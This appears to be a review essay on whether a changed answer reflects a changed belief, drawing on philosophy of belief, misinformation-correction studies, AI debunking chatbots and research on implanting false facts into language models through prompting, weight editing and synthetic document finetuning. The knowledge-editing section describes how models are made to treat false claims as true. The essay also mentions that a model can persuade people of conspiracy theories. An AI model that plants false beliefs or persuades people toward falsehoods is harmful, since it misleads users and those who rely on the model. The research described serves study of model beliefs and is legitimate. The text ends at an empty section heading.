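# Does Changing an Answer Change the Belief? Evidence from People and Language Models

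## What it means for an answer to change while a belief stays

Believing something means, roughly, taking it to be true. People usually find out what someone believes by asking, and researchers mostly do the same with language models (programs that answer questions by predicting text). But a person or a model can start answering a question differently while whatever produced the old answer remains and still affects what they do. Psychologists face this problem when they study misinformation, conformity and prejudice, as do machine-learning researchers when they try to change what a model treats as fact.

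A *stated answer* is what a person or model says when asked directly about a claim. A *belief representation* is whatever a brain or model stores that represents the claim as true and guides inference and action.

The philosopher Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, describes a driver called Ben. Ben reads an email saying that the bridge he takes to work will close for a month, and he sees at once that he will need another route. If asked at breakfast the next morning, he would sincerely say that the bridge is closed, but he drives to it anyway and remembers the email only when he gets there. The day after, he does it again. He also forgets to leave extra time, and he talks his spouse into fetching the dry cleaning although his new route goes past the shop.

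Something similar happens with language models. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave a model instructions that presented false facts as true, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual figure is 350°F. The model generally used the false facts, even in tasks that never mentioned them directly. But its original answers often came back when the researchers told it to answer from common sense and first principles, or had a second model argue against the claim.

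### Four combinations

An answer can change or stay the same, and so can the belief representation behind it. That gives four possibilities.

| Stated answer | Belief representation | A person | A language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | Someone learns that "LOL" means "laughing out loud" and not "lots of love", says so when asked, and stops putting it in condolence messages | After further training, the model gives a new baking temperature and also uses it in recipes and oven software |
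| Changes | Stays | Ben says the bridge is shut and drives to it | The model gives the new temperature because its instructions contain it, and reverts under challenge |
| Stays | Changes | A Muscovite in 1937 comes to think Stalin's purges are wrong and keeps praising them in public | Further training changes what the model treats as true, but a standing instruction keeps it giving the old reply |
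| Stays | Stays | A reader sees a correction, distrusts it and answers as before | The instructions contain an absurd claim and the model goes on answering from its training |

Anyone who asks only the direct question will confuse Ben with the person who has really learned what "LOL" means, and the Muscovite with the reader who ignored the correction.

Another difference is that Ben means what he says, while the Muscovite is hiding an opinion. Social psychologists have studied this gap between public statements and private beliefs since the 1950s. In *Attitude Change as a Function of Response Restriction*, Kelman (1953) wrote that very little was known about how conforming to a group relates to real changes of attitude, and noted that some people conform outwardly to their group's norms without really accepting them. In *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, Kelman (1958) named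 three processes of influence, which CommonLit's teaching text *Conformity* briefly defines. In compliance, a person goes along in public but privately keeps the original belief, out of a need for approval or a fear of rejection. In identification, a person conforms to someone they like and respect. In internalization, a person comes to hold the view both publicly and privately.

Compliance fits easily in the table as public compliance without private acceptance, and internalization fits as private acceptance. Identification is harder to place because a view that someone adopts out of admiration may be sincere and still fade along with the admiration. In a later chapter, Kelman described being mainly interested in when induced changes are temporary and superficial and when they last and become part of a person's wider beliefs and values.

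Models have a rough counterpart to compliance, though it need not involve any fear of rejection. If a developer instructs a model to pretend that a false claim is true, its answers may look just like those of a model that treats the claim as fact.

### Where a language model keeps a fact

A language model contains a very large number of adjustable values, called *weights*. In training, the model receives the start of a passage and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly so that the model would give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. After many such adjustments, the weights hold a lot of information about the world, but not in a form that a person could read directly.

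The *prompt* is the text the model receives. It includes the user's question and often a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the developer. As the model processes this text, each layer computes a long list of numbers for each word. These numbers are the model's *activations*. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give the example prompt "New Orleans is in". Information from "New" and "Orleans" moves forward into the numbers for "in", which a good model uses to give "Louisiana" a high probability. So the activations combine what the model learned in training with what the prompt contains.

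A model's weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, so a standard model starts each conversation without the information from earlier prompts. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore distinguish two ways in which a model's beliefs might change over time: during training, as the weights change, or temporarily, as the model processes a prompt or a longer exchange with a user. *Fine-tuning*, the further training of an already trained model, also changes the weights.

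*Knowledge editing* means altering a model so that it treats a chosen fact differently. Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of doing this. The simplest is prompting, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. They had another model write 20 system prompts, each as convincing as possible, and used the one that worked best.

Mechanistic editing changes the particular weights that researchers think store the fact. The method in this study, AlphaEdit, works only on single statements with a subject and an object. For example, it can change "the optimal temperature for cake baking is 350F" by replacing 350F with 450F. To implant a fact with a background story and consequences, the researchers had to break the story into single-sentence claims and edit in each one.

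Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) is closer to how a model first learned its facts. The researchers start with several paragraphs about a world in which the false claim is true. A language model then writes a large and varied set of documents from that world, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, and the model under study trains on them by predicting their text. Slocum and colleagues mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a marker at the start of each synthetic document, because without these precautions the model tended to bring up the implanted fact in answer to unrelated questions. They measured belief depth, meaning how far an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge. SDF often did well on this measure where prompting and mechanistic editing failed, though much less so for claims that contradict basic knowledge.

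Prompting doesn't change the weights, so whatever the model learned about cakes in training must still be there. Mechanistic editing and SDF do change the weights, but it is an open question whether they replace the old fact or only add something that usually outweighs it.

### What counts as a change of belief

Did Ben's belief change when he read the email? That depends on what a belief is, and philosophers have given quite different answers.

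Many philosophers think of a belief as a representation stored in the mind. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, gives it no thought for several days, and then mentions it while watching a video about molluscs. Something stayed in memory and later helped to cause the remark. To count as a belief, the stored representation must also be ready for use in reasoning and planning. On this account, a belief changes when the representation changes or stops playing that role, and a new answer is only a sign that this may have happened. Ben could well have two representations, one from the email and an older one from years of commuting.

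Philosophers who accept stored representations disagree about their format, and the format affects how far one change should spread. If beliefs are like a map, moving a mountain north immediately changes its distance from everything else. If they are more like sentences, a person who revises one still has to work out what follows for the others, and may never do so. The sentence picture makes it easier to understand how Ben could know about the bridge and not think of the dry cleaner's.

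Schwitzgebel prefers to treat a belief as a cluster of dispositions to say, do, feel and conclude certain things. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin will say so and object when others deny it, but will also skate warily and shudder at the thought of falling through. A person can have part of such a cluster and lack the rest. Schwitzgebel's main case is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent and yet is more surprised by a good essay when the student is Black. He compares her to a computer that crashes only after a print job. One could call it stable or unstable for some purposes, but to describe it accurately, one has to say when it crashes. He calls cases like Juliet's "in-between", and on his view Ben's belief has partly changed, because he says something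 different at breakfast but still steers the same way.

Others give a yes or no answer to whether Juliet believes in equality, and Schwitzgebel discusses four such positions. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler go by her sincere judgement, so they hold that she simply believes in equality. David Hunter goes by her everyday behaviour. Darrell Rowbottom argues that people shift between beliefs as the context changes, and Brie Gertler attributes both beliefs to Juliet at once. Schwitzgebel objects that we cannot tell from the shifting view what Juliet believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking of neither proposition. That is a fair objection to a theory of belief, but we would also expect behaviour to shift with context if two stored beliefs were competing.

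In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2007) uses the term *alief* for something that sincere judgement leaves out. An alief is a bundle of associations, typically a representation together with a feeling and a readiness to act, triggered by something in the surroundings or in one's own thoughts. Gendler once flew to Baltimore without her wallet and borrowed cash from a friend. While explaining that she needed the cash because she had no wallet, she searched her bag for the wallet to put it in. She had not forgotten that the wallet was missing, and she argues that an alief guided her hand. Similarly, visitors to a glass walkway above the Grand Canyon believe that it will hold them but still shrink back. In an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin, people watched sugar being poured into two bottles, chose which one to label as sodium cyanide, and were then reluctant to eat from it.

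On Gendler's account, belief follows the evidence, so Ben's belief changed completely when he read the email, and only an alief remained. Schwitzgebel replies that she distinguishes belief from alief too sharply. Habits respond to evidence too. When Schwitzgebel starts parking in a new lot, he soon walks the right way without thinking about it. And what people say they believe often responds very little to evidence. His reply seems right for Ben, whose habit would probably give way after enough mornings at a closed bridge. It is less convincing for the walkway, where people who have no doubt about the structure still feel afraid of the drop.

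There may also be no hidden fact to find. In *True Believers*, Dennett says a realist treats whether someone has a belief like whether they have a virus, as an internal matter that observers can guess at. An interpretationist treats it more like whether they have style or talent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Dennett's own view, a system has a belief if attributing that belief is a good way to capture the pattern in its behaviour. For example, when Heddy boards up her windows and stocks up on provisions, the pattern makes sense once we say that she believes a hurricane may be coming. On this view, a belief changes when a different attribution starts to fit better. Dennett accepts that two incompatible attributions might fit equally well, in which case there may be no fact about which is correct. This could be true of someone who says one thing and does another, and it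 would then be a mistake to look for their "real" belief.

### When a model's internal state counts as a belief

Researchers studying people's beliefs have mostly had to rely on behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that language models provide less useful behavioural evidence but much better access to their internals. A model's behaviour consists almost entirely of text, and it is unclear whether it has preferences from which its beliefs could be inferred. But researchers can inspect and alter every weight and activation, and restart from exactly the same state. So Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal representation of truth, some way in which the model marks a sentence as true or false and then uses the mark to produce its output. They set four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

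*Accuracy* means that the representation should usually be right on settled questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. If a model's success does not depend on tracking the truth, there is little reason to talk about its beliefs. But many other properties correlate with truth on these questions, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners, and a representation of one of those properties would also pass this test.

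*Coherence* means that the representation should be consistent with logic and meaning. Swapping the two halves of "Paris is in France and Proust was French" should not change how the representation classifies the sentence, while negating a sentence should reverse its classification. We can check this even when nobody knows the truth. For example, we do not know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but it must be one or the other.

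*Uniformity* means that the model should represent truth the same way across subjects, so that a method that works on statements about cities also works on statements about numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this condition is partly for researchers' convenience. A model could track truth differently for each topic, but researchers would then have no single representation to read.

*Use* means the representation should affect what the model does. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. Researchers could alter its activations so that the model represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead, that is some evidence that it was using the representation.

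Accuracy needs care when the belief in question is a false one that researchers have implanted. Such a belief fails by design on its own claim. Herrmann and Levinstein's answer is to establish a reliable way of reading true beliefs first and then use it to look for false ones. They also leave open how a model's beliefs ought to change over time. For people there is a standard Bayesian rule: if *P*₀ gives a person's degrees of belief before learning *E*, and *E* is all that they learn, then afterwards

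*P*₁(*A*) = *P*₀(*A* | *E*)

for any claim *A*. In words, the new confidence in *A* should equal the old confidence in *A* on the supposition that *E* is true. Herrmann and Levinstein hesitate to demand anything like this of a model whose weights are changing.

It may be that no model meets the four conditions well. Herrmann and Levinstein reject one common argument for doubt, that a language model cannot know anything because it only predicts sequences. They think this confuses a system's training goal with the means it uses to reach it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans still track the truth about many things. Evidence from actual models gives a stronger reason for doubt. Even closely related types of statement can have different "directions" of truth in a model's activations, which counts against uniformity. One model that Slocum and colleagues trained used a false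 law of gravity to solve physics problems, then correctly identified the same law as an error when they asked it to criticise a text. It is hard to say without qualification whether this model believed the law.

*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's beliefs stay consistent as the text it is working on grows longer. Larger size alone did not improve consistency. Further training on code and mathematics did, but it also led to more logical failures, so a model's surface consistency may be a poor guide to the consistency of its beliefs. For now it seems safest to treat "the model believes this" as shorthand for a set of tendencies that usually, but not always, go together, much as Schwitzgebel would treat Juliet's beliefs.

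### Overwriting or competition

Suppose a person or a model believes something and then learns the opposite. One hypothesis is that the new learning overwrites the old belief, so the old belief can't return. The rival hypothesis is that both beliefs remain, and the context determines which one the person or model uses to answer.

Overwriting fits the idea that all of a person's beliefs form one connected web. In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) describe this web as a single store with one copy of each belief, where all the other beliefs adjust to stay consistent when one changes. They think people instead keep beliefs in many separate fragments, each consistent within itself, though two fragments can contradict each other for years. People normally update one fragment at a time, and several fragments may hold copies of the same belief, so a correction changes only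 the copy that is active at the time. If this is right, the hardest beliefs to change should be those with the most copies, such as the belief that one is a good person, and not necessarily truths of logic or mathematics.

Part of their evidence comes from conditioning. A dog learns in one room that a bell means food. In a second room, the experimenter rings the bell without food until the dog stops salivating. Back in the first room, the bell makes it salivate again with no new training. Researchers have found this effect, called renewal, in almost every type of conditioning where they have looked for it, including in humans, and after as many as 160 trials without the reward. Sometimes the old response returns with time alone. Bendaña and Mandelbaum explain that the fragment from the first room was inactive during the retraining and so never changed. They give the same explanation for why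 a person's implicit bias can return shortly after experimenters reduce it.

Renewal is good evidence that retraining does not erase what the dog learned. It is weaker evidence about beliefs like Ben's, since linking a bell with food may be much simpler than believing that a bridge is open. Bendaña and Mandelbaum set aside whether conditioning produces associations or full propositions, and say that their argument works either way. Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that fragments do not correspond to anything psychological in the contexts where philosophers usually invoke them. Bendaña and Mandelbaum see no important difference between two separate stores and a single store with only half accessible at a time. The competition hypothesis can be true however this dispute is settled, because it requires only that the old belief still exists and can still guide behaviour, wherever it is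 stored.

Prompting a model does not change its weights, so a claim in the prompt can affect the answer but cannot erase what the weights store. For people and fine-tuned models, researchers have to test whether the old belief remains. If the old answer returns without new evidence for it, some of the old belief must have survived. If it does not return, the belief may be gone, or the researchers may not have tried the context that would bring it back or waited long enough.

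## Asking people the same question again after weeks or months

The most direct way to find out whether a correction has lasted is to ask again later. Participants rate how true a claim is, read a correction, and rate the claim again right away, then once more weeks or months later. A control group rates the claim at the same times without seeing the correction, so researchers can tell how much the answers would have changed anyway, for example because of the news.

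The rating straight after the correction matters because, without it, researchers can't tell whether people who still believe a claim a month later were never convinced by the correction, or were convinced until it wore off. When a corrected belief drifts back towards its level before the correction, this is called *belief regression*. Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2023) set out to explain it in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*.

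The study recruited 699 American adults online, and 612 of them came back a month later. Everyone rated 32 claims, half true and half false, from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true). A control group of 202 read nothing about the claims, while the other 410 read a short text about each one. For the false claim that mercury in vaccines can cause harm, the text repeated the claim and labelled it false. It then explained that vaccines contain ethyl mercury, which the body soon gets rid of, rather than toxic methyl mercury, which builds up, and cited a World Health Organization expert panel. The texts about true claims confirmed them in the same format. Participants also rated how surprising they found each text, to make sure they read it.

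Afterwards, everyone rated the claims again. Those who had read the texts were also asked to recall whether the researchers had told them each claim was true or false. A month later they answered both sets of questions again. People believed the false claims (a rating of 6 or more) in about 12% of cases straight after the corrections and in 27% a month later.

To measure the drift for each person, the researchers calculated

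*b* = (*d* − *i*) / (*p* − *i*)

where *p* is the rating before the correction, *i* the rating immediately after it, and *d* the delayed rating. The bottom of the fraction is how far the correction lowered the rating, and the top is how far the rating climbed back. Suppose someone starts at 8, drops to 2 after the correction and answers 5 a month later. Then *b* = (5 − 2)/(8 − 2) = 0.5, so half of the correction's effect has gone. A value of 0 means that all of the effect lasted, and 1 means that the person is back where they started. Above 1, the person has ended up more convinced than before the correction, and below 0 the rating has gone on falling.

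About 78% of participants had an index between 0 and 1, with 12% below 0 and 10% above 1. The index is not very informative about people whose ratings hardly changed after the correction, because someone who goes from 5 to 4 and back to 5 gets a 1, as does someone who goes from 9 to 1 and back to 9. The researchers excluded nine people whose index was not meaningful, including one whose rating had not changed after the corrections.

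### Forgetting the correction

People who remembered the corrections less well after a month also showed more belief regression. The correlation was 0.58, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The square of the correlation, about 34%, is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for.

But both measures contain a lot of random error, which makes any relationship between them look weaker than it is. The reliability of the memory score was 0.85 and that of the index only 0.61, so even a perfect relationship would have produced a correlation of about √(0.85 × 0.61) = 0.72. Dividing 0.58 by 0.72 gives 0.81, and squaring that gives about 0.66. This is how Swire-Thompson and colleagues reach their main result, an estimate that memory for the correction would explain 66% of the variance in belief regression if both were measured without error.

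There are two obvious reasons why someone might believe a claim a month after reading that it is false. They may remember the correction and disagree with it, which Swire-Thompson and colleagues call dissent, or they may have forgotten it. The table gives each as a share of all answers about false claims.

| | Straight after the correction | One month later |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the claim | 11.7% | 27.4% |
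| Believes it, and remembers that the researchers called it false (dissent) | 7.0% | 6.2% |
| Believes it, and thinks that the researchers called it true (forgetting) | 4.1% | 15.6% |

In the remaining cases of belief, people were unsure what the researchers had told them. Dissent hardly changed over the month, while forgetting almost quadrupled. So most people who went back to believing a claim had forgotten what the correction said, rather than thought of new objections to it. Of those who thought after a month that a claim was true, 78% had correctly labelled it false straight after reading the correction.

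What people learned about true claims faded as well. In a comparison of eight true and eight false claims that began at similar distances from the ends of the scale, the index averaged 0.37 for the true claims and 0.49 for the false ones, a difference that could be due to chance. People lost much of what they had just learned about both kinds of claim, which makes it less likely that false beliefs are especially prone to return.

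However, part of the correlation between memory and belief probably arises because many people inferred what the researchers had said from what they now believed. Someone who has forgotten what the researchers said should answer "unsure", but most people who still believed a false claim said that the researchers had called it true. Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that it made no difference which question came first. That makes it unlikely that people adjusted one answer to fit the other, but they could still have been guessing what the researchers had said.

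Varying how memorable a correction is would better test whether memory is the cause. Two experiments in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (2025) came close to this by comparing three correction formats: only the false headline, only a true headline that contradicted it, or both, with the false one first. Participants rated the headlines again immediately after the corrections, then a week later in one experiment and a month later in the other. Showing both headlines lowered belief in the false one the most and best helped people recognise with confidence that it had been corrected. Confident recognition was associated with lasting improvement, whereas people who were less sure improved less and sometimes became less accurate.

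### Reminders

Chae, Groeling and Song (2026), in *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, studied the timing more closely in two preregistered experiments with 6,983 people in total. Fact-checks changed people's beliefs immediately, but the effects had mostly disappeared within two weeks. According to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *Lessons learned extend the power of a fact check with accuracy prompts*, the effects started to weaken after about five to seven days.

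This is faster than in Swire-Thompson and colleagues' study, where about half of the effect on the matched false claims remained after a month. The two rates are hard to compare because the materials and participants differed. One possible reason for the difference is that Swire-Thompson and colleagues had people stop and rate their surprise at each correction. They say this may have led them to underestimate how much people forget outside the laboratory.

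In their second experiment, Chae and colleagues assigned participants to different delays to compare their effects. They also sent some participants "accuracy reminders", which asked them to keep thinking about whether the claims were accurate but did not repeat the fact-check. People who got the reminders were more likely to retain the correction for up to two weeks.

The reminders contained no new evidence against the claims, so if a nudge to think about accuracy is enough to keep a correction effective, people who seem to have lost the correction may still have it in memory but fail to recall it. This fits the idea that an old belief and a correction can both stay in memory and compete. It is also possible that the reminders just made people more cautious about believing anything, or let them guess what the researchers hoped to find.

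Chae and colleagues also looked for *belief echoes*, Thorson's term for the effects that negative political information still has on people's attitudes after it has been discredited. For example, a voter may accept that a story about a politician is false and still like the politician less. Thorson found belief echoes in three experiments, even when a correction immediately followed the information. Chae and colleagues found no lasting belief echoes after the fact-checks they studied.

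### Arguing with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that a correction can last. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Some then had a three-round conversation in which OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo argued against the theory, while a control group talked to the model about something unrelated. Everyone then rated their theory again, and in one of the two experiments the researchers asked again after 10 days and two months.

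Costello, Pennycook and Rand also put the chatbot on a public website, which Dollman (2025) describes in *Debunkbot Analysis*. Visitors write down their theory and what convinced them of it. The model receives these reasons and the visitor's level of confidence, with instructions to persuade the visitor very effectively to drop the belief. Most of the model's messages are over 400 words, while most of the visitors' replies are under 50.

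The conversations reduced belief in the chosen theory by about 20%, so someone who started at 80 would fall to 64. The researchers report that the effect lasted at least two months, that it occurred even in people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and that belief in unrelated conspiracy theories also fell a little. On Swire-Thompson and colleagues' index, a reduction that lasted in full would score 0.

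In June 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, issued an editorial expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of possible problems while a journal looks into them. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the authors had learned of inconsistencies that made some of the published values hard to reproduce. When they investigated, they found that their analysis had not applied the participant screening rules as the article described, and that an error in merging code had left stray spliced rows in the public dataset. They sent *Science* a corrected analysis and said that its results matched the original ones in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Costello told the news site Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that none of the findings or conclusions would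 change.

The corrected data, released in September 2026, leave 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second after screening. The main analyses use the 2,044 of these 2,094 people who gave ratings both before and after the conversation. In the corrected record, the reduction is still about 20% and is still described as lasting two months.

So the faults do not seem to have produced the main result. But only the first experiment had follow-ups after 10 days and two months, so the evidence that the change lasts comes from at most 748 people, fewer than the headline number.

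### Later tests of the chatbot

Other experiments have found the immediate effect many times. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed there had been fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. Conversations with an AI model lowered their confidence more than an unrelated conversation or a plain statement that the theory was wrong. The people who had been surest changed the most. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), a separate team in the Netherlands and Germany, found that belief in conspiracy theories about health also fell.

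Dollman's figures from the public website are weaker evidence. After the conversation, 61% of visitors were less certain of their theory, 23% were as certain as before and 17% were more certain. But the site had no control group and no follow-up, and most visitors left before the end. Those who stayed and gave details about themselves were mostly highly educated Democrats, and some may not have believed the theory they typed in.

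*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a report from the ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, describes a preregistered experiment with 1,224 American adults who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. The experiment compared two control conditions with a debunking conversation, held with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The ADL reports that belief in the theories fell substantially, and that people who started with unfavourable views of Jews came to see them more favourably. It calls the reduction durable, although the report's abstract gives no figures for a later follow-up.

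The method seemed less likely to work on brand-new theories, since there is hardly any evidence yet for a model to use against them. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tried it within about a week and a half of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and of the killing of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They studied 472 people who held conspiratorial views about the Trump shooting and 1,042 who held them about Kirk's death. Some argued with a model about the theory, some read a list of 15 checked facts, and some debated with a model whether cats or dogs make better companions.

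After each attack, arguing with the model lowered participants' belief in their own theory by about 7 points out of 100 more than the debate about pets did. It also lowered belief more than the list of facts did, by 5.6 points in the Trump study and 6.5 in the Kirk study. The drop was smaller than for older theories, but it is surprising that there was one at all when so little was known. In the Trump conversations, the model relied less on facts than it did with older theories and more on advice to be careful while information was scarce.

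The follow-ups gave mixed results. They covered different events from the original conversations, so they tested whether the new scepticism had spread, not whether people still gave the same answer about the same theory. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police arrested a gunman who had been hiding on Trump's property. People who had argued with the model about the first attempt were less likely than the other participants to expect a cover-up of the second, with about half the odds of saying that the truth would stay hidden from most people. However, only 270 of the original 462 believers with a recorded condition took part in this follow-up, and the researchers had not preregistered the Trump study.

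The Kirk follow-up was larger and preregistered, and 872 people came back. The earlier conversation made no detectable difference to conspiracy beliefs about a new event, an attack on a church in Michigan. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower among people who had argued with the model, a difference that was barely statistically significant. When the researchers adjusted for who had come back, the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer significant.

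Costello, Rabb and colleagues also ran a "persistence analysis" to test whether people who changed more in the original session gave less conspiratorial answers a month later. About 12% of the original change showed up in beliefs about the church attack, and 19% in beliefs about other theories. They call this evidence only suggestive because the analysis does not compare randomly assigned groups, and people who drop a theory easily may differ from others in ways that also affect their later answers.

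### Why some changes last longer

Nobody seems to have used short corrections with one group and long conversations with another to address the same false claims, then followed both groups for months. Without that experiment, it is hard to know why the effects of conversations appear to last when those of fact-checks fade. The Kirk and Trump studies had one group read a list of facts and another have a conversation, but in the follow-ups the researchers combined the people who had read the facts with those who had talked about pets, so the results can't show whether the effect of a list of facts fades sooner than that of a conversation.

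Memory is the most obvious explanation. In Swire-Thompson and colleagues' study, participants read 32 texts of about 57 words each, one after another. Someone who spends several minutes defending a single theory against a persistent opponent has much more to remember about that theory and far fewer other topics to confuse it with.

The AI also responds to the reasons the believer gave. *Just the facts* reports an experiment with 1,297 people that varied the conversations in eight ways, and the effect held up under most of them. Costello, Rabb and colleagues say that facts and evidence mattered most. It doesn't seem to matter much whether people know they are talking to a machine, since *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports a reduction even when people took the AI for a human. Persuasive arguments are not always accurate, however, and in *AI can effectively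 promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that a model can also persuade people to believe a conspiracy theory.

Answering someone's reasons for a belief could make a change last even after they forget the conversation. Many people think mercury in vaccines is harmful only because they heard it somewhere. Once they forget the correction, the claim sounds as plausible as it did before. But suppose someone believes the moon landing was a hoax because the flag seems to wave, and then learns why a flag would move like that without wind. They may forget who explained it and still find the hoax theory less convincing. If Bendaña and Mandelbaum are right that people store several copies of a belief in separate fragments, going through a believer's reasons one at a time might also reach more of the copies. Both ideas are plausible, but these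 experiments tested neither.

Persuasion sometimes grows over time instead of fading, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. A message from a source that people distrust may have little influence at first and more later on. Kumkale and Albarracín reviewed many such studies in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* and found that this happened when both the arguments and the reason for distrusting them made a strong impression at the start. The usual explanation is that people remember the arguments but stop connecting them with the source. Swire-Thompson and colleagues point out that a correction could lose influence over time if people remember it but forget that it came from a reliable source.

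### What a steady answer can hide

A rating is still a stated answer, even if someone gives it months after the correction. Schwitzgebel's driver Ben might say every day for a month that the bridge is closed and still set off towards it on some mornings. Costello, Pennycook and Rand also found changes in what people intended to do, but people reported those intentions in a survey, so they are stated answers too.

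People may also repeat an earlier answer because they remember giving it. This probably matters little in Swire-Thompson and colleagues' study, because few people could remember 32 separate ratings for a month. Anyone who did remember their rating from just after the correction and wanted to be consistent would have shown less belief regression, so the regression in the study is hard to explain this way. Memory is a bigger concern in the conspiracy experiments, because participants described a single theory in their own words and argued about it for several minutes. They could much more easily remember the theory and roughly how far they gave way.

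Some participants may also say what they think the researchers want to hear. Costello, Rabb and colleagues doubt that this explains their results. They cite earlier work that found little of this behavior in anonymous online experiments, and they think people are unlikely to remember a study's purpose one or two months later. The argument about memory is reasonable for questions about a new event, but less so when the same researchers ask the same question about the same theory again.

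Even an unchanged number may mean little. On the public website, the confidence slider started at 50, so a visitor who never moved it appeared to be 50% sure both before and after the conversation. About 3% of visitors gave that pair of answers. Some of them may have been undecided, and others may have left the slider where it was.

When people drop out of a study, a change can look more durable than it is. Suppose 100 people rate their belief at 80, and a conversation lowers every rating to 60. Two months later, half are still at 60 and half have returned to 80, so the true average is 70. If all 50 of those who stayed at 60 answer the follow-up but only 10 of the others do, the average among those who answer is about 63, and most of the change seems to have lasted even though half of it is gone.

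Researchers can partly correct for participants who don't come back. In their follow-ups, Costello, Rabb and colleagues gave extra weight to participants whose demographic details and ratings before and after the original conversation resembled those of the people who were missing. But this information was collected on the day of the conversation, so it can't show whether people stayed away because their old belief had since returned. It helps most to reach nearly everyone again, as Swire-Thompson and colleagues did with 88% of their participants. Researchers can also check whether the effect remains if they assume that everyone who is missing went back to their starting rating.

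## Learning a claim together with a warning that it is false

People in the correction studies rated a claim before learning that it was false. Often, however, a claim and the warning that it is false appear together, as when a fact-checker repeats a hoax to deny it. A reader who understands the warning has no reason to start believing the claim, but might remember the claim and forget the warning. Researchers have found something like this in both people and language models.

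### Accepting first and rejecting second

Descartes thought that people can understand an idea before deciding whether to accept it. Spinoza thought that understanding an idea includes accepting it, and that rejecting it takes a second step. *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) turned these positions into two theories of memory and compared them to two libraries. A Cartesian librarian reads each new book and tags it as fiction or non-fiction, so a book with no tag is one that nobody has read. A Spinozan librarian tags only the fiction, which saves work, but a new novel looks like non-fiction until someone has read it. On the Spinozan hypothesis, human memory has only "false" tags, and people treat anything untagged as true.

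Both librarians end up with the same answers if they have time to finish, so Gilbert and colleagues interrupted the tagging. They told 35 students that the experiment was about learning a language naturally. A screen showed sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor", with nonsense words presented as Hopi, a Native American language. A few seconds after most sentences, the word "true" or "false" appeared. Sometimes a tone sounded three-quarters of a second later, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. At the end, they tried to remember which sentences had been true and which false.

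Without the tone, the students correctly identified 55% of both the true and the false sentences. With it, they still got 58% of the true sentences right, but only 35% of the false ones. They also called false sentences true more often, 33% of the time instead of 21%, but did not call true sentences false more often. If people stored tags for both true and false sentences, the tone should have interfered with both. However, the experiment was small, with only two interrupted false sentences per student, and the rise from 21% to 33% narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

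People may assume that what they read is true merely because it usually is, in which case someone who expects a falsehood should be able to start by assuming it is false. Gilbert and colleagues tested this with videos of smiling men, telling students either before or after each face whether the man was really happy. Interruption again made students mistake false smiles for true ones, and telling them in advance did not help. But each of the 18 students saw only one interrupted false smile with advance warning, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

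A third experiment had no interruptions. Students learned facts about an imaginary animal, the glark, and then judged statements about it. Sometimes they speed-read a statement about ten seconds before judging it. Speed-reading a false statement, such as "Glarks have brown fur", lowered their accuracy on it from 83.1% to 75.5%. When they judged the statement both times instead, their accuracy improved. So seeing a false statement twice did not by itself cause the errors.

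These experiments mostly tested memory for a label. In *You can't not believe everything you read*, Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) tested whether people would also act on information they knew to be false. Participants read about a criminal defendant, with some details marked as false, and recommended a prison sentence. According to the essay *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, readers with no extra task recommended 7.03 years when the false details made the crime seem worse and 6.03 years when they made it seem less serious. The false details influenced recommendations more when readers were busy with a second task. In another experiment, time pressure similarly increased the influence of false information on how much people liked a student.

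### When the effect disappears

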